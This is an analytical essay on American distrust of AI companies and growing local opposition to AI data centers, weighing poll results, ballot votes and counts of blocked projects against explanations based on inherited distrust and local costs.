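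Suppose half of people are wary, and each of them has an 80% chance of distrusting social media companies and, independently, an 80% chance of distrusting AI companies. For the other half, both chances are 40%. Then 60% of people distrust social media companies, and 40% distrust both kinds of company (64% of the wary half and 16% of the other half). So two-thirds of the people who distrust social media companies also distrust AI companies (40 out of 60), compared with half of the people who do not (20 out of 40). A pollster would find a gap of 17 points, and a commentator might well conclude that AI companies had inherited the distrust, even though nobody's opinion of Facebook affected their opinion of OpenAI in this example.

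Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with the same level of trust in banks, newspapers and government. If those who distrust Facebook are still more likely to distrust OpenAI, general wariness is no longer a good explanation. Even then, distrust of AI could be lowering trust in the older tech companies, since someone afraid of losing a job to AI may come to think worse of Meta and Google because they sell it. The most useful evidence would come from surveying the same people repeatedly, starting before they had any opinion of AI.

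Without such evidence, we can compare the timing of the two national trends. Concern about AI rose from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and August 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Confidence in large technology companies was 26% in both June 2022 and June 2023. After that, concern hardly changed, while confidence in the companies fell. If distrust of the companies were driving worry about AI, the two trends should have moved together more closely.

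This comparison is evidence against a simple version of the inheritance claim, in which each loss of trust in technology companies produces more fear of AI. Distrust could still have carried over more slowly. People who learned from Facebook to expect the worst might have had no opinion of AI until ChatGPT gave them a reason to form one, and then quickly formed a bad one.

The parties' changing views are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI companies inherited the distrust. Gottfried and colleagues report that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly in 2024. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats who were confident in AI fell from 56% to 44% in less than two years, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The Washington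 Times (2026) reports that an Axios Harris poll of company reputations also found a new partisan gap in views of AI companies.

Both parties had lived through the same privacy scandals, so the scandals cannot explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. The change of government in 2025 is a better explanation. President Trump promoted AI, and many technology executives appeared with him in public. Opinions that can reverse within two years for political reasons probably do not rest entirely on memories of Facebook's privacy scandals. Yet the reversal left the national totals almost unchanged, and the scandals may still help explain why both parties are so wary.

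When one AI system fails, people may also trust others less. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2023) described mistakes made in public services, such as errors in calculating disability benefits. When an algorithm had made the mistake, participants expected other algorithms to fail too. When a person had made it, they were less likely to expect the same of other people, apparently because they see AI systems as more alike than people. The experiments suggest that when one AI company disappoints people, they trust its competitors less too, but they did not test whether distrust passes from a social network to a chatbot.

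### Reasons that AI companies supplied themselves

AI companies may have earned the public's distrust themselves, rather than inheriting it from platforms like Facebook and Google. The strongest evidence is the fear of losing jobs, which was the most common worry in every state in Anthropic's survey. Nationally, 64% worried about it, compared with 56% who worried about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% who worried about misinformation. Critics of Facebook and Google rarely accused them of causing mass unemployment.

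Fear of job losses is also growing. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to McClain and Park. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, the share rose from 73% to 79% in one year. People worry less about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers fear technology will make their job obsolete, though that is up 7 points from a year earlier.

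The rise in concern about AI among young adults is particularly consistent with a fear of job losses. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 39% to 55%, and the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 56% to 47%. The national level of concern barely changed because these shifts canceled out.

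Trust in business fell most clearly among people under 30, who also have the most to lose if companies stop hiring beginners. The share of them who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% a year later, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Young adults had known about the platforms' scandals for years, so the scandals are unlikely to explain such a sudden change.

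Using AI does not seem to cause fear of job losses directly. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who did not use it at all. Experience with AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid it. Young adults are an exception, since they use chatbots more than older adults and are no less worried.

AI-generated junk is another plausible reason. Merriam-Webster chose "slop", meaning low-quality content that people churn out with AI, as its 2025 word of the year. In a Pew survey that June, 76% of adults said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a picture, video or text, and 53% were not confident that they could. People usually see this material in a feed on Facebook, YouTube or TikTok, and the companies that run Facebook and YouTube also make tools for generating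 it, so annoyance with AI junk is hard to separate from annoyance with platforms.

Warnings from its own executives set AI apart from earlier consumer technology. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two years later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, promised in Facebook's early years to connect the world.

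Warnings of this kind do seem to affect people. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophe and remained just as concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The researchers did not test how the headlines affected trust in AI companies. Some people might trust a chief executive more for being frank, while others might ask why the company is building something it considers so dangerous. Without an experiment, nobody knows which reaction is more common.

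People disagree about whether AI companies inherited distrust partly because they treat old and new reasons for it as competing explanations. As Anthropic points out, the leading fears about AI all have a precedent in an earlier technology. Factory machines replaced workers, smartphones made people feel dependent, and social media spread false stories. People could have learned from the platforms without transferring their opinion of any particular company. They may expect a useful, cheap product from a large technology company to have drawbacks that appear later, because that is what happened with the platforms.

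Privacy is the clearest example of inherited distrust, and it is the subject on which Annenberg's respondents were most pessimistic about AI. In the survey reported by Gottfried and colleagues, 71% of adults expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure. Few of them could have based their expectation on anything OpenAI had done with their data.

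The security incidents and staff resignations at AI companies in 2026 cannot explain most of these results. The best-known cases became public from the end of July onward, after Pew and Gallup had finished their confidence polls and while Rutgers was completing its interviews. These events could still have lowered trust since then, and Gallup's next poll on confidence in large technology companies will be the first in that series to reflect any effect.

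## How strong is resistance to AI data centers?

Opposition to AI data centers has grown much faster than distrust of the companies that build them. Gallup's measure of confidence in large technology companies fell 7 points between 2024 and 2026. In polls for Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, opposition to a nearby data center rose about 33 points in one year.

### From an even split to three in four

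In August 2025, 43% of Heatmap's respondents said they would support a data center near their home and 42% said they would oppose one, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026). NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition reached 51% in February 2026, 71% in May and about 75% in August. Heatmap used the same wording each time. The August 2026 poll covered 2,045 registered voters, more than six in ten of whom were strongly opposed.

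Support also fell, to 21% by May, turning a 1-point lead for data centers into a 50-point deficit in nine months. Opposition grew fastest between February and May, by 20 points, compared with 9 points in the previous six months and about 4 in the following three. Exit polls in November found 76% opposed, so opposition seems to have leveled off at around three-quarters. *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, a late November poll by Rasmussen Reports, found less opposition, but one low result from a different pollster is weak evidence of a decline.

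The polling firm Change Research asked registered voters about data centers at three distances. The table, from its *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), gives support first and opposition second.

| Where the data center would be | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
| In the respondent's local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
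| Near the respondent's home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

Gallup describes the public's attitude as "not in my backyard", and people do object more to data centers close to home, but that can't explain the rise in opposition. Opposition to building locally was 12 points higher than opposition to building nationally in March 2025, 10 points higher in December and 12 points higher in April 2026. This gap barely changed while opposition to building nationally almost quadrupled.

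Voters' early answers were probably not firm. Most had heard little or nothing about local data centers in early 2025, and about a fifth took no side on building them nationally. Some of the apparent change in opinion may come from people forming a view for the first time.

These two series are also less independent than they look, because Embold Research, which conducts Heatmap's polls, is part of Change Research. Gallup has no such connection, and the 71% opposition it found in March 2026 is close to the other results from that spring. In the same survey, Gallup asked about a local nuclear power plant in parallel wording, and 53% were opposed. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. But few Americans have had a nuclear plant proposed near them in that time, so respondents may have seen a nuclear plant as a remote possibility and a data center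 as a real one.

### Why the polls disagree about the level

The lowest of the well-known figures for opposition is the 46% that ITIF and Public First, a consulting firm, reported in August 2026. ITIF wants more data centers built, so it had little reason to exaggerate the opposition. Data centers had the least support of ten kinds of development, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds*, with 26% compared with 58% for new housing, 48% for a road or highway, 47% for a solar farm, and 35% for a power plant or other electrical infrastructure. Of the respondents, 49% would rather leave nearby land undeveloped even if a data center were its only viable use.

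The 46% is low mainly because so many respondents took neither side. Excluding such respondents from both polls narrows the gap between ITIF's result and Heatmap's May result from 25 points to 13.

Many of the people who give neutral answers may have no opinion. In March 2026, YouGov surveyed 2,187 people for *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026). Asked about a national ban on data centers, 45% were not sure, 35% supported it and 20% opposed it. After follow-up questions, 52% backed a ban at the national, state or county level. But about one in ten of all respondents backed some kind of ban and also supported a data center in their own county, so a fair number had not thought the matter through.

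The place named in the question explains more of the spread. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that when Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers, 40% opposed them in the U.S., 52% in the state and 65% in their own town. "Near where you live" probably sounds closer than "in your community". Heatmap also surveyed only registered voters, who are more likely than other adults to follow local politics and have a view.

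Results differ even between polls of the same state. In the spring of 2026, an Emerson College poll found 55% of Ohioans opposed and a Fox News poll found 65%. In late 2026, probably between two-thirds and three-quarters of voters with an opinion would oppose a data center near them, and most of those opponents would feel strongly.

### Who objects

Most Republicans and Democrats oppose local data centers, but Democrats oppose them more strongly. In the CBS News exit poll, 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats objected to a data center in their area. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents voted for Democratic candidates, but that most Republicans were also opposed and still voted Republican. In Gallup's poll, 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans.

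In Change Research's April survey, about half of Republicans supported building data centers nationally, twice the share of Democrats, but more than half of Republicans opposed one in their own area.

Gallup found no meaningful difference in total opposition by age, race, education or income, or between cities and the countryside. The lack of an age difference is surprising, because young adults have much less confidence in large technology companies than older people do. Women were more likely than men to be strongly opposed (55% of women and 43% of men).

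Opposition was somewhat higher in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%) than in the East (68%) and West (63%). Rural voters oppose data centers about as much as everyone else, although developers often present the projects as an opportunity for rural counties. In Heatmap's August poll, rural opponents outnumbered rural supporters by 63 percentage points.

### What the counts of blocked projects include

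People often tell pollsters they oppose things they would never act against, so the number of projects opponents have stopped is a better measure of resistance than polls. However, published counts of those projects differ greatly.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, publishes the most quoted totals for blocked or delayed projects. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years up to early 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found nearly as much in three months as its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reported for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) put the second-quarter total at about half that of the first quarter.

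Other counts include only canceled projects. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Clark and colleagues counted at least 88 cancellations since 2021. The research firm Sightline had only nine cancellations in its database in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

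| Source of the count | Period | What it covers | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | About two years to early 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | At least $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| TechSpot, from Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
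| McLaren, from Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Clark and colleagues | 2021 to May 2026 | Canceled | At least 88 | – |

Most of the conflict between the figures comes from counting delayed projects. In Data Center Watch's first report, opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed projects worth $46 billion, so blocked projects made up 28% of the $64 billion total. A delayed project may also appear in the totals for several quarters, so adding those totals could count it more than once. The first report's total matches Relae's figure for the third quarter of 2026 only by coincidence.

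The dollar values are also unreliable. They come from developers' announcements, which usually give the cost of a complete campus that might take years to build, and a few very large proposals can make up most of a quarter's total. The stopped projects in Relae's count averaged $4 billion, while those in Data Center Watch's second-quarter count averaged $1.5 billion. Data Center Watch also sells its detailed findings, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, puts the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million. This must be an error, presumably for $271 billion, since a single quarter accounts for $64 billion.

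Even the larger totals are modest next to what companies plan to build. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie counted 241 gigawatts of proposed US data centers at the end of 2025, up from 93 gigawatts a year earlier, and about 80 gigawatts of that was under active development, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). A proposed 800-megawatt campus in Janesville, Wisconsin, would have cost $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia News (2026), or $10 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $130 billion in projects that opponents blocked or delayed in early 2026 would amount to roughly 13 gigawatts, about a sixth of the capacity under active development. The share would be smaller if the announced values include the computers, which can cost more than the buildings.

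At the end of 2025, developers added half as much capacity to their plans as in the previous quarter, which Wood Mackenzie attributed to long waits for grid connections. In October 2026 construction starts were still growing fast despite the cancellations and moratoriums, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*. In *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026), Wannie Park, whose company manages energy for data centers, says that developers who meet a ban go somewhere else. Park has an interest in saying so, but the construction figures suggest that he is mostly right so far.

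### Project Blue in Tucson

It can be hard to say whether opponents have stopped a project, as with Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona. Clark and colleagues describe it as canceled because of its water use. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted to build a data center campus on 290 acres of county land southeast of the city, and promised to invest $3.6 billion and create about 180 permanent jobs. In June 2025 the county supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell and rezone the land. Beale then needed Tucson to annex the site so that the city's water utility could serve it.

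"Project Blue" was a code name. County officials had signed confidentiality agreements, and the supervisors voted before the public knew which company would use the buildings. In July the news site Arizona Luminaria published a 2023 county memo that named Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Google had used similar secrecy in The Dalles two decades earlier, but in Tucson the company's name came out before the city council had made its decision.

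Hundreds of people attended public meetings that summer, and most were opposed. They mainly argued that a desert city that had spent decades persuading households to save water should not supply water to a data center. Beale promised to build a pipeline for treated wastewater and to replace the water the campus used, but the campus would have used drinking water until the pipeline was ready. Residents also expected higher electricity bills, thought 180 jobs were too small a benefit, and resented the secrecy. On August 6, 2025, the council voted unanimously against annexation.

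Beale continued without the city. It redesigned the cooling system so that the campus would not need Tucson's water, and in December 2025 state regulators approved a contract for the local power company to supply it with electricity. Residents had defeated the water plan and forced a better design, but they had not stopped the data center. A count of cancellations in August 2025 would have included Project Blue, but by December there was good reason to remove it.

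### Bans and pauses

Counts of local bans vary for similar reasons. Clark and colleagues found more than 50 counties with bans in May 2026, nearly all of them short-term. Gioino reported 69 jurisdictions with moratoriums, or temporary bans, the same month. Heatmap counted more than 530 places in August, but included cities and towns as well as counties, and places that restricted data centers without banning them.

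Residents of some states have fewer ways to act on their opposition. In the Caltech survey, support for a statewide ban was similar in Texas and Michigan, though the sample in each state was small. Yet twelve Michigan counties had bans, compared with one in Texas. Texas counties have no general power to zone land, so most could not easily refuse a data center even if residents opposed it.

Maine's legislature passed an 18-month statewide moratorium on data centers in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for one planned at a closed mill in the town of Jay. New York went further when Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on July 14 that pauses state environmental permits for data centers for up to a year while officials study their effects. The order exempts applications that were already complete. Legislators had also passed a data center bill in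 June, but Hochul had not signed it by late August.

Texas has far more at stake. In September, two huge sites were under construction there, including one of 6,400 megawatts meant mostly for Anthropic. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the legislature passes rules on water, electricity, air and property rights. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

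Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. If several of those states adopted long moratoriums, developers would find it much harder to move elsewhere than when a single county refuses them.

### The November ballots

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side favoring limits won 40 of the 41 measures counted by Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. Lundry, who ran a website that tracked the results, counted 46 wins out of 47. Much of the difference is in Maine, where Lundry lists seven pauses and Ballotpedia lists three.

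By Ballotpedia's count, voters approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and ten other measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. They defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Few of the measures were close, and the median winning share was about 77%.

In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on each of the four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn each rezoning, which suggests they wanted to keep out future developers too.

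The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Other measures about procedure also had less support than bans. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, approved public votes on very large developments by only 55% to 45%. People who dislike data centers do not necessarily want more planning rules for other projects.

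Landslides in 40 places do not show that typical American towns would vote the same way. Measures usually reach the ballot because a developer has proposed a project or opponents have organized, so the sample leans toward places where feeling was already strong. About 260,000 people voted on them, a tiny fraction of the midterm electorate. The exit polls are better evidence about the country as a whole, and they also found about three-quarters opposed.

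Voters have also removed local officials over data centers. In April, voters in Festus, Missouri, ousted four council members who had backed a $6 billion project. In November, residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data center, recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had supported it.

The effect of data centers on the races for Congress is harder to measure. In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, but about 90% said the same of government corruption and the cost of living each. In a pre-election poll of 1,952 registered voters that OpenAI paid for, 3% chose data centers as their single most important issue, placing it 14th out of 15. Candidates who campaigned against data centers won major races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, but many of them might have won anyway, since Democrats gained more than 260 state legislative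 seats across the country.

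## Does distrust of technology companies explain the resistance?

The November votes showed what residents of those towns wanted, but not why. One voter in Wilmington, Ohio, may have opposed the rezoning because she expected a higher electricity bill, and her neighbor because he has hated Facebook since 2018. The distrust explanation is that opposition to data centers mainly expresses distrust of AI and the companies building it. The local-cost explanation is that opposition mainly reflects what people believe a data center does to bills, water, land and noise nearby. The local-cost explanation can be right even if those beliefs are false.

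The answer matters to developers because they can pay for their own power lines but can do little about distrust caused by past scandals such as Cambridge Analytica.

### The case for each explanation

John Elijah's October 2026 essay for Resilience begins with how quickly and widely opinion turned against data centers. In Ohio, for example, both parties' nominees for governor wanted to pause new projects. Elijah argues that people use data centers to pass judgment on AI because AI is hard to see, even for those who use it daily, and a data center is the one part of it with a particular location where people can vote on it. He also argues that in judging AI, people are judging the technology companies, which Americans once trusted without asking for proof.

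Elijah concedes that most opponents cite water, power, land and bills, but he thinks some of these complaints may be exaggerated. The effect on household bills looks small in most places so far, though prices on the mid-Atlantic grid have jumped, partly because of data centers. Elijah thinks opposition this strong to effects this small means that something else is also motivating people.

Something similar happened in the 1960s, when advisers to the US government proposed a National Data Center to hold federal statistics in one place. The plan caused such alarm about privacy that the government dropped it. The legal scholar Arthur Miller thought the plan had become a focus for vague discontent with computers in general.

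Others share Elijah's view. *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses* (Merchant, 2026) describes one mass opposition to big technology companies, which also includes opposition to Flock's license-plate cameras and glasses with built-in AI. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, that many opponents object to AI itself and see stopping data centers as the way to stop it.

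Andy Masley, a blogger who is very worried about dangerous AI, argued the opposite in August 2026. He noticed that commentators of all persuasions were blaming the backlash on whatever they had always complained about. He attributed it instead to years of news stories about strange new buildings that used alarming amounts of water and power. Few reporters compared those amounts with what the surrounding area already used. One widely repeated claim was that data centers had raised electricity bills by 267%, but the figure described a wholesale price at one point on the New York grid, near a nuclear plant that had closed.

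Masley argues that readers had come to assume data centers were bad for a town before the building boom reached their own towns. He thinks AI plays a smaller part, since people with mixed feelings about it have little reason to check whether what they have heard about the buildings is true. He warns that this conclusion is convenient for him, because he often writes about exaggerated claims against data centers.

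Some commentators combine the two explanations. They argue that a data center brings together several things people already dislike, including AI, big money and almost any new construction, while offering few jobs in return, and that people then raise whichever complaint comes to mind. This would explain why residents who hear about water-saving cooling or large tax payments so often say they do not believe it. But the combined view is hard to test, because it fits nearly any poll result.

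Parts of the AI industry blame China for fueling resistance to data centers. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, pro-AI groups describe many hostile posts from foreign accounts, but admit they cannot say how many come from China or its proxies. Examples include "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers that is based in Bangladesh, and an account in Africa that repeated a story American newspapers had already published. The people running such pages may only want advertising money. Elijah and Masley, who disagree about nearly everything else here, both think foreign influence has been minor.

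### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If distrust is the main cause | If local costs are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Other buildings linked to technology companies | People resist them too | People accept them if they bring jobs and use little water and power |
| Reasons opponents give | AI and the companies | Bills, water, noise and land |
| Who objects | People who distrust the companies, wherever they live | People who expect to bear the costs |
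| Timing | Opposition rises as trust falls | Opposition rises as proposals and news about their costs spread |
| Same building, different owner or AI rules | Many people change their minds | Few people change their minds |

None of these predictions is certain to hold. For example, someone who distrusts Meta may still complain about water at a public hearing, because that is the argument that works there.

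### Why do people welcome warehouses?

In the University of Virginia experiment, researchers asked each person about only one type of facility, which was a data center, warehouse, nuclear plant or landfill. Cole reports that they chose warehouses because people associate them with Amazon, as they associate data centers with AI, but warehouses offer more permanent jobs and use fewer resources. People liked the warehouse most, and liked even the nuclear plant more than the data center.

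The team also asked respondents how much each facility would benefit them, their neighborhood, town, state and country. Respondents expected the least local benefit from data centers, but thought they would benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants would. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits kept growing with distance from home. Willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether people expected it to benefit their town.

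Respondents also wrote down whatever came to mind. One in three people who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those who judged a data center did, and a fifth of their comments were skeptical.

With about 200 people per facility, these figures have a margin of error of about 7 points each way for shares near 50%. The gap between 33% and 15% is too large to be chance, but only about six people were skeptical about data center jobs. Cole reports the order in which people ranked the facilities but not the percentages, so the experiment alone is weak evidence that data centers are less welcome than nuclear plants. Gallup's 18-point gap between the two makes that result believable.

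People rated data center developers the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, and the researchers take this as support for the distrust explanation. UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people who judge a data center are really judging the AI industry. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, told Kutner (2026), in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, that people are "channeling that resistance into data centers".

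The results fit the local-cost explanation at least as well. Expected benefit to the town, which has nothing to do with Facebook's past, strongly predicted who would accept a facility. Cole attributes the poor opinion of data center developers to the lack of local benefits. If that is right, people distrust the developer because the town gets a bad deal, and they need not have felt that distrust beforehand.

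The warehouse result is a particular problem for Elijah's argument. Masley points out that blocking an Amazon warehouse would be one of the best ways for residents to strike back at Big Tech, because a warehouse changes how a whole town shops. Yet warehouses are among the most popular buildings that pollsters ask about, so a link to a large technology company is evidently not enough to make a building unpopular. Harvard's November 2025 survey scored support from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). E-commerce warehouses scored 0.61, car factories 0.57, data centers 0.51 and petrochemical plants 0.37, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

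Still, the Virginia question did not name Amazon, and some respondents probably pictured Walmart or a parcel company. Amazon used its own name in 2018 when it announced plans for offices in Queens, New York, with 25,000 jobs and nearly $3 billion in public incentives. It withdrew three months later amid protests, although a poll that month found most of the state's voters in favor. Many people will accept the jobs whoever offers them, while a smaller number object to the company strongly enough to organize against it.

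Masley also relies on the good ratings people give these companies when asked about them by name. In the survey he cites, only 5% strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. Even Facebook, at 22%, had more people approving than disapproving. People with such mild opinions seem unlikely to block a data center out of revenge.

This is good evidence against revenge as a motive, but people can like Google Maps and still doubt what Google tells the county about water use. In *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026), Climate Power asked voters whom they trusted more to protect communities from data centers' harms. They picked Big Tech companies 26% of the time, compared with 48% for electric utilities and 49% for oil and gas companies. Harris voters and Trump voters gave almost identical answers. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and "Big Tech" is an unflattering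 label, but "oil and gas" isn't flattering either.

### What opponents say

Opponents of AI data centers mostly cite local harms. In April 2026, Gallup asked members of its panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, with 18% each citing water and energy, and 16% mentioned pollution or noise. About one in five brought up the quality of local life, and a similar share brought up higher bills or other economic costs.

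AI came further down the list. Masley reports that 14% of opponents expressed a negative view of AI in general and 13% named a specific concern about it. Gallup did not say how far the two groups overlap, so the share who mentioned AI could be anywhere from 14% to 27%. Elijah uses the same figures to support his own view, observing that a fear of AI taking jobs has nothing to do with a nearby data center. Masley observes that at least 73% of opponents did not mention AI, and his is the better reading of what people consciously think.

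Masley reports that a Fox News poll in July asked opponents of data centers for their primary reason, and most chose the immediate effects of the building. Because the poll allowed only one answer, AI could still be a common secondary reason.

People agree with complaints about companies more often than they volunteer them. When the consulting firm Milltown Partners offered voters a list of concerns, 67% chose rising energy bills and 59% chose companies keeping most of the gains from AI, according to Bove. Most people probably believe this about companies, but it does not seem to be their first thought about a data center.

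Online posts show much the same pattern as polls. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers. Posts against outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1. Of the opposing arguments, 42.8% were mainly about resource use, 34.2% about secrecy and disputes over siting, and only 8% about political and corporate accountability.

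The share for resources is probably too high, because the researchers' rules automatically counted any post that expressed concern about water or electricity as opposition. The share for secrecy does reflect distrust, but people who complain that officials signed confidentiality agreements distrust the developer for something it did in their own county. That distrust doesn't depend on earlier social media scandals.

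These answers may not give people's real reasons. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. People explain their choices with whatever reason seems sensible, so someone who dislikes the company behind a data center may object to its water use instead, because that sounds more sensible.

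Public hearings push people further in this direction. A zoning board can weigh traffic, noise and water supply, but it usually cannot refuse a permit because residents dislike the applicant's other products, so opponents with lawyers soon learn to talk about noise instead. This cannot explain Gallup's results, since people don't need a legal argument to answer a survey, but many of the arguments against data centers that television viewers hear come from people at hearings.

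### Who objects

Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May 2026, with extra interviews in five states where companies are building data centers. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that opinions of AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did. Only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, which is the survey's most quoted result. Many commentators, including Elijah, treat this as evidence that opponents are really objecting to something else.

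The 8% figure for opponents is much weaker evidence than it looks. Bove reports that 8% of Americans in general also said they knew for certain that they lived near a data center. If both figures are right, opponents are as likely as anyone else to know of one nearby. Few people know of one, so the share among opponents would be low even if everyone who did was angry about it.

The small share of people living near a data center also limits how well living nearby could predict opposition. In Milltown's survey, 34% opposed a data center near their home. Even if all of the 8% who lived near one had been opposed, living nearby could have accounted for only about a sixth of the differences in opinion. Opinions of AI vary across the whole sample, so they could have accounted for much more.

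Living nearby may also be the wrong measure of cost. Pew found that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, so most of these people apparently do not know it. Many existing data centers are modest buildings in cities, while residents are now fighting huge proposed campuses. A new campus can also raise electricity prices for people a hundred miles away on the same grid, so a household there that expects to pay more has a local-cost reason to object.

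Milltown also has an interest in the result because it advises AI companies, and Milltown Partners' *Behind the backlash* advertises the messages most likely to change people's minds. A communications firm has more to sell if resistance comes from distrust than if it comes from the price of transformers. Unlike most other polls from that spring, Milltown's found slightly more support for a nearby data center (38%) than opposition, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*.

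The Harvard survey instead examined which beliefs about a data center went with support for it. People who thought one would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. That difference shrank by about half once the researchers accounted for other beliefs, and expected quality of life in the community then had the strongest link to support. But people who already dislike the idea will naturally say that it would make life worse, so their answers about quality of life explain little about why they oppose it.

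The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. The two groups' opposition to data centers differed by only 4 points. If that opposition were mainly a judgment on AI, heavy users should have been much less opposed than non-users.

So opinions of AI are less closely linked to opposition to data centers than Milltown's headline suggests, at least for the opinions that come with using AI. Opinions of the companies could still matter, since someone can enjoy a chatbot and distrust its maker.

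### Changing one thing in the question

People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable, but a pollster can change one detail in a question and compare the answers. In April 2026 Change Research tested two descriptions of data centers, one that mentioned powering technologies such as AI and one that mentioned only storing and processing data. With AI in the question, 55% of voters opposed building data centers nationally and 35% supported it. Without it, 51% were opposed and 37% in support. The two versions gave nearly the same results for a data center in the local area or near home.

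If half of the 2,702 voters saw each version, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 4 points, so mentioning AI made little or no difference. This is only weak evidence against the distrust explanation. Neither version named a company, and by April 2026 many voters had heard that data centers were for AI, so they would still have known this when the question didn't mention AI.

Masley cites another survey in which an "AI data center" was meaningfully less popular than a traditional one. He suggests this may be because people know that AI data centers tend to be much larger. In the same data, 11% more people opposed a computer chip plant than an ordinary factory. A connection with AI does seem to make a project somewhat less popular, but traditional data centers were already much less popular than other kinds of building.

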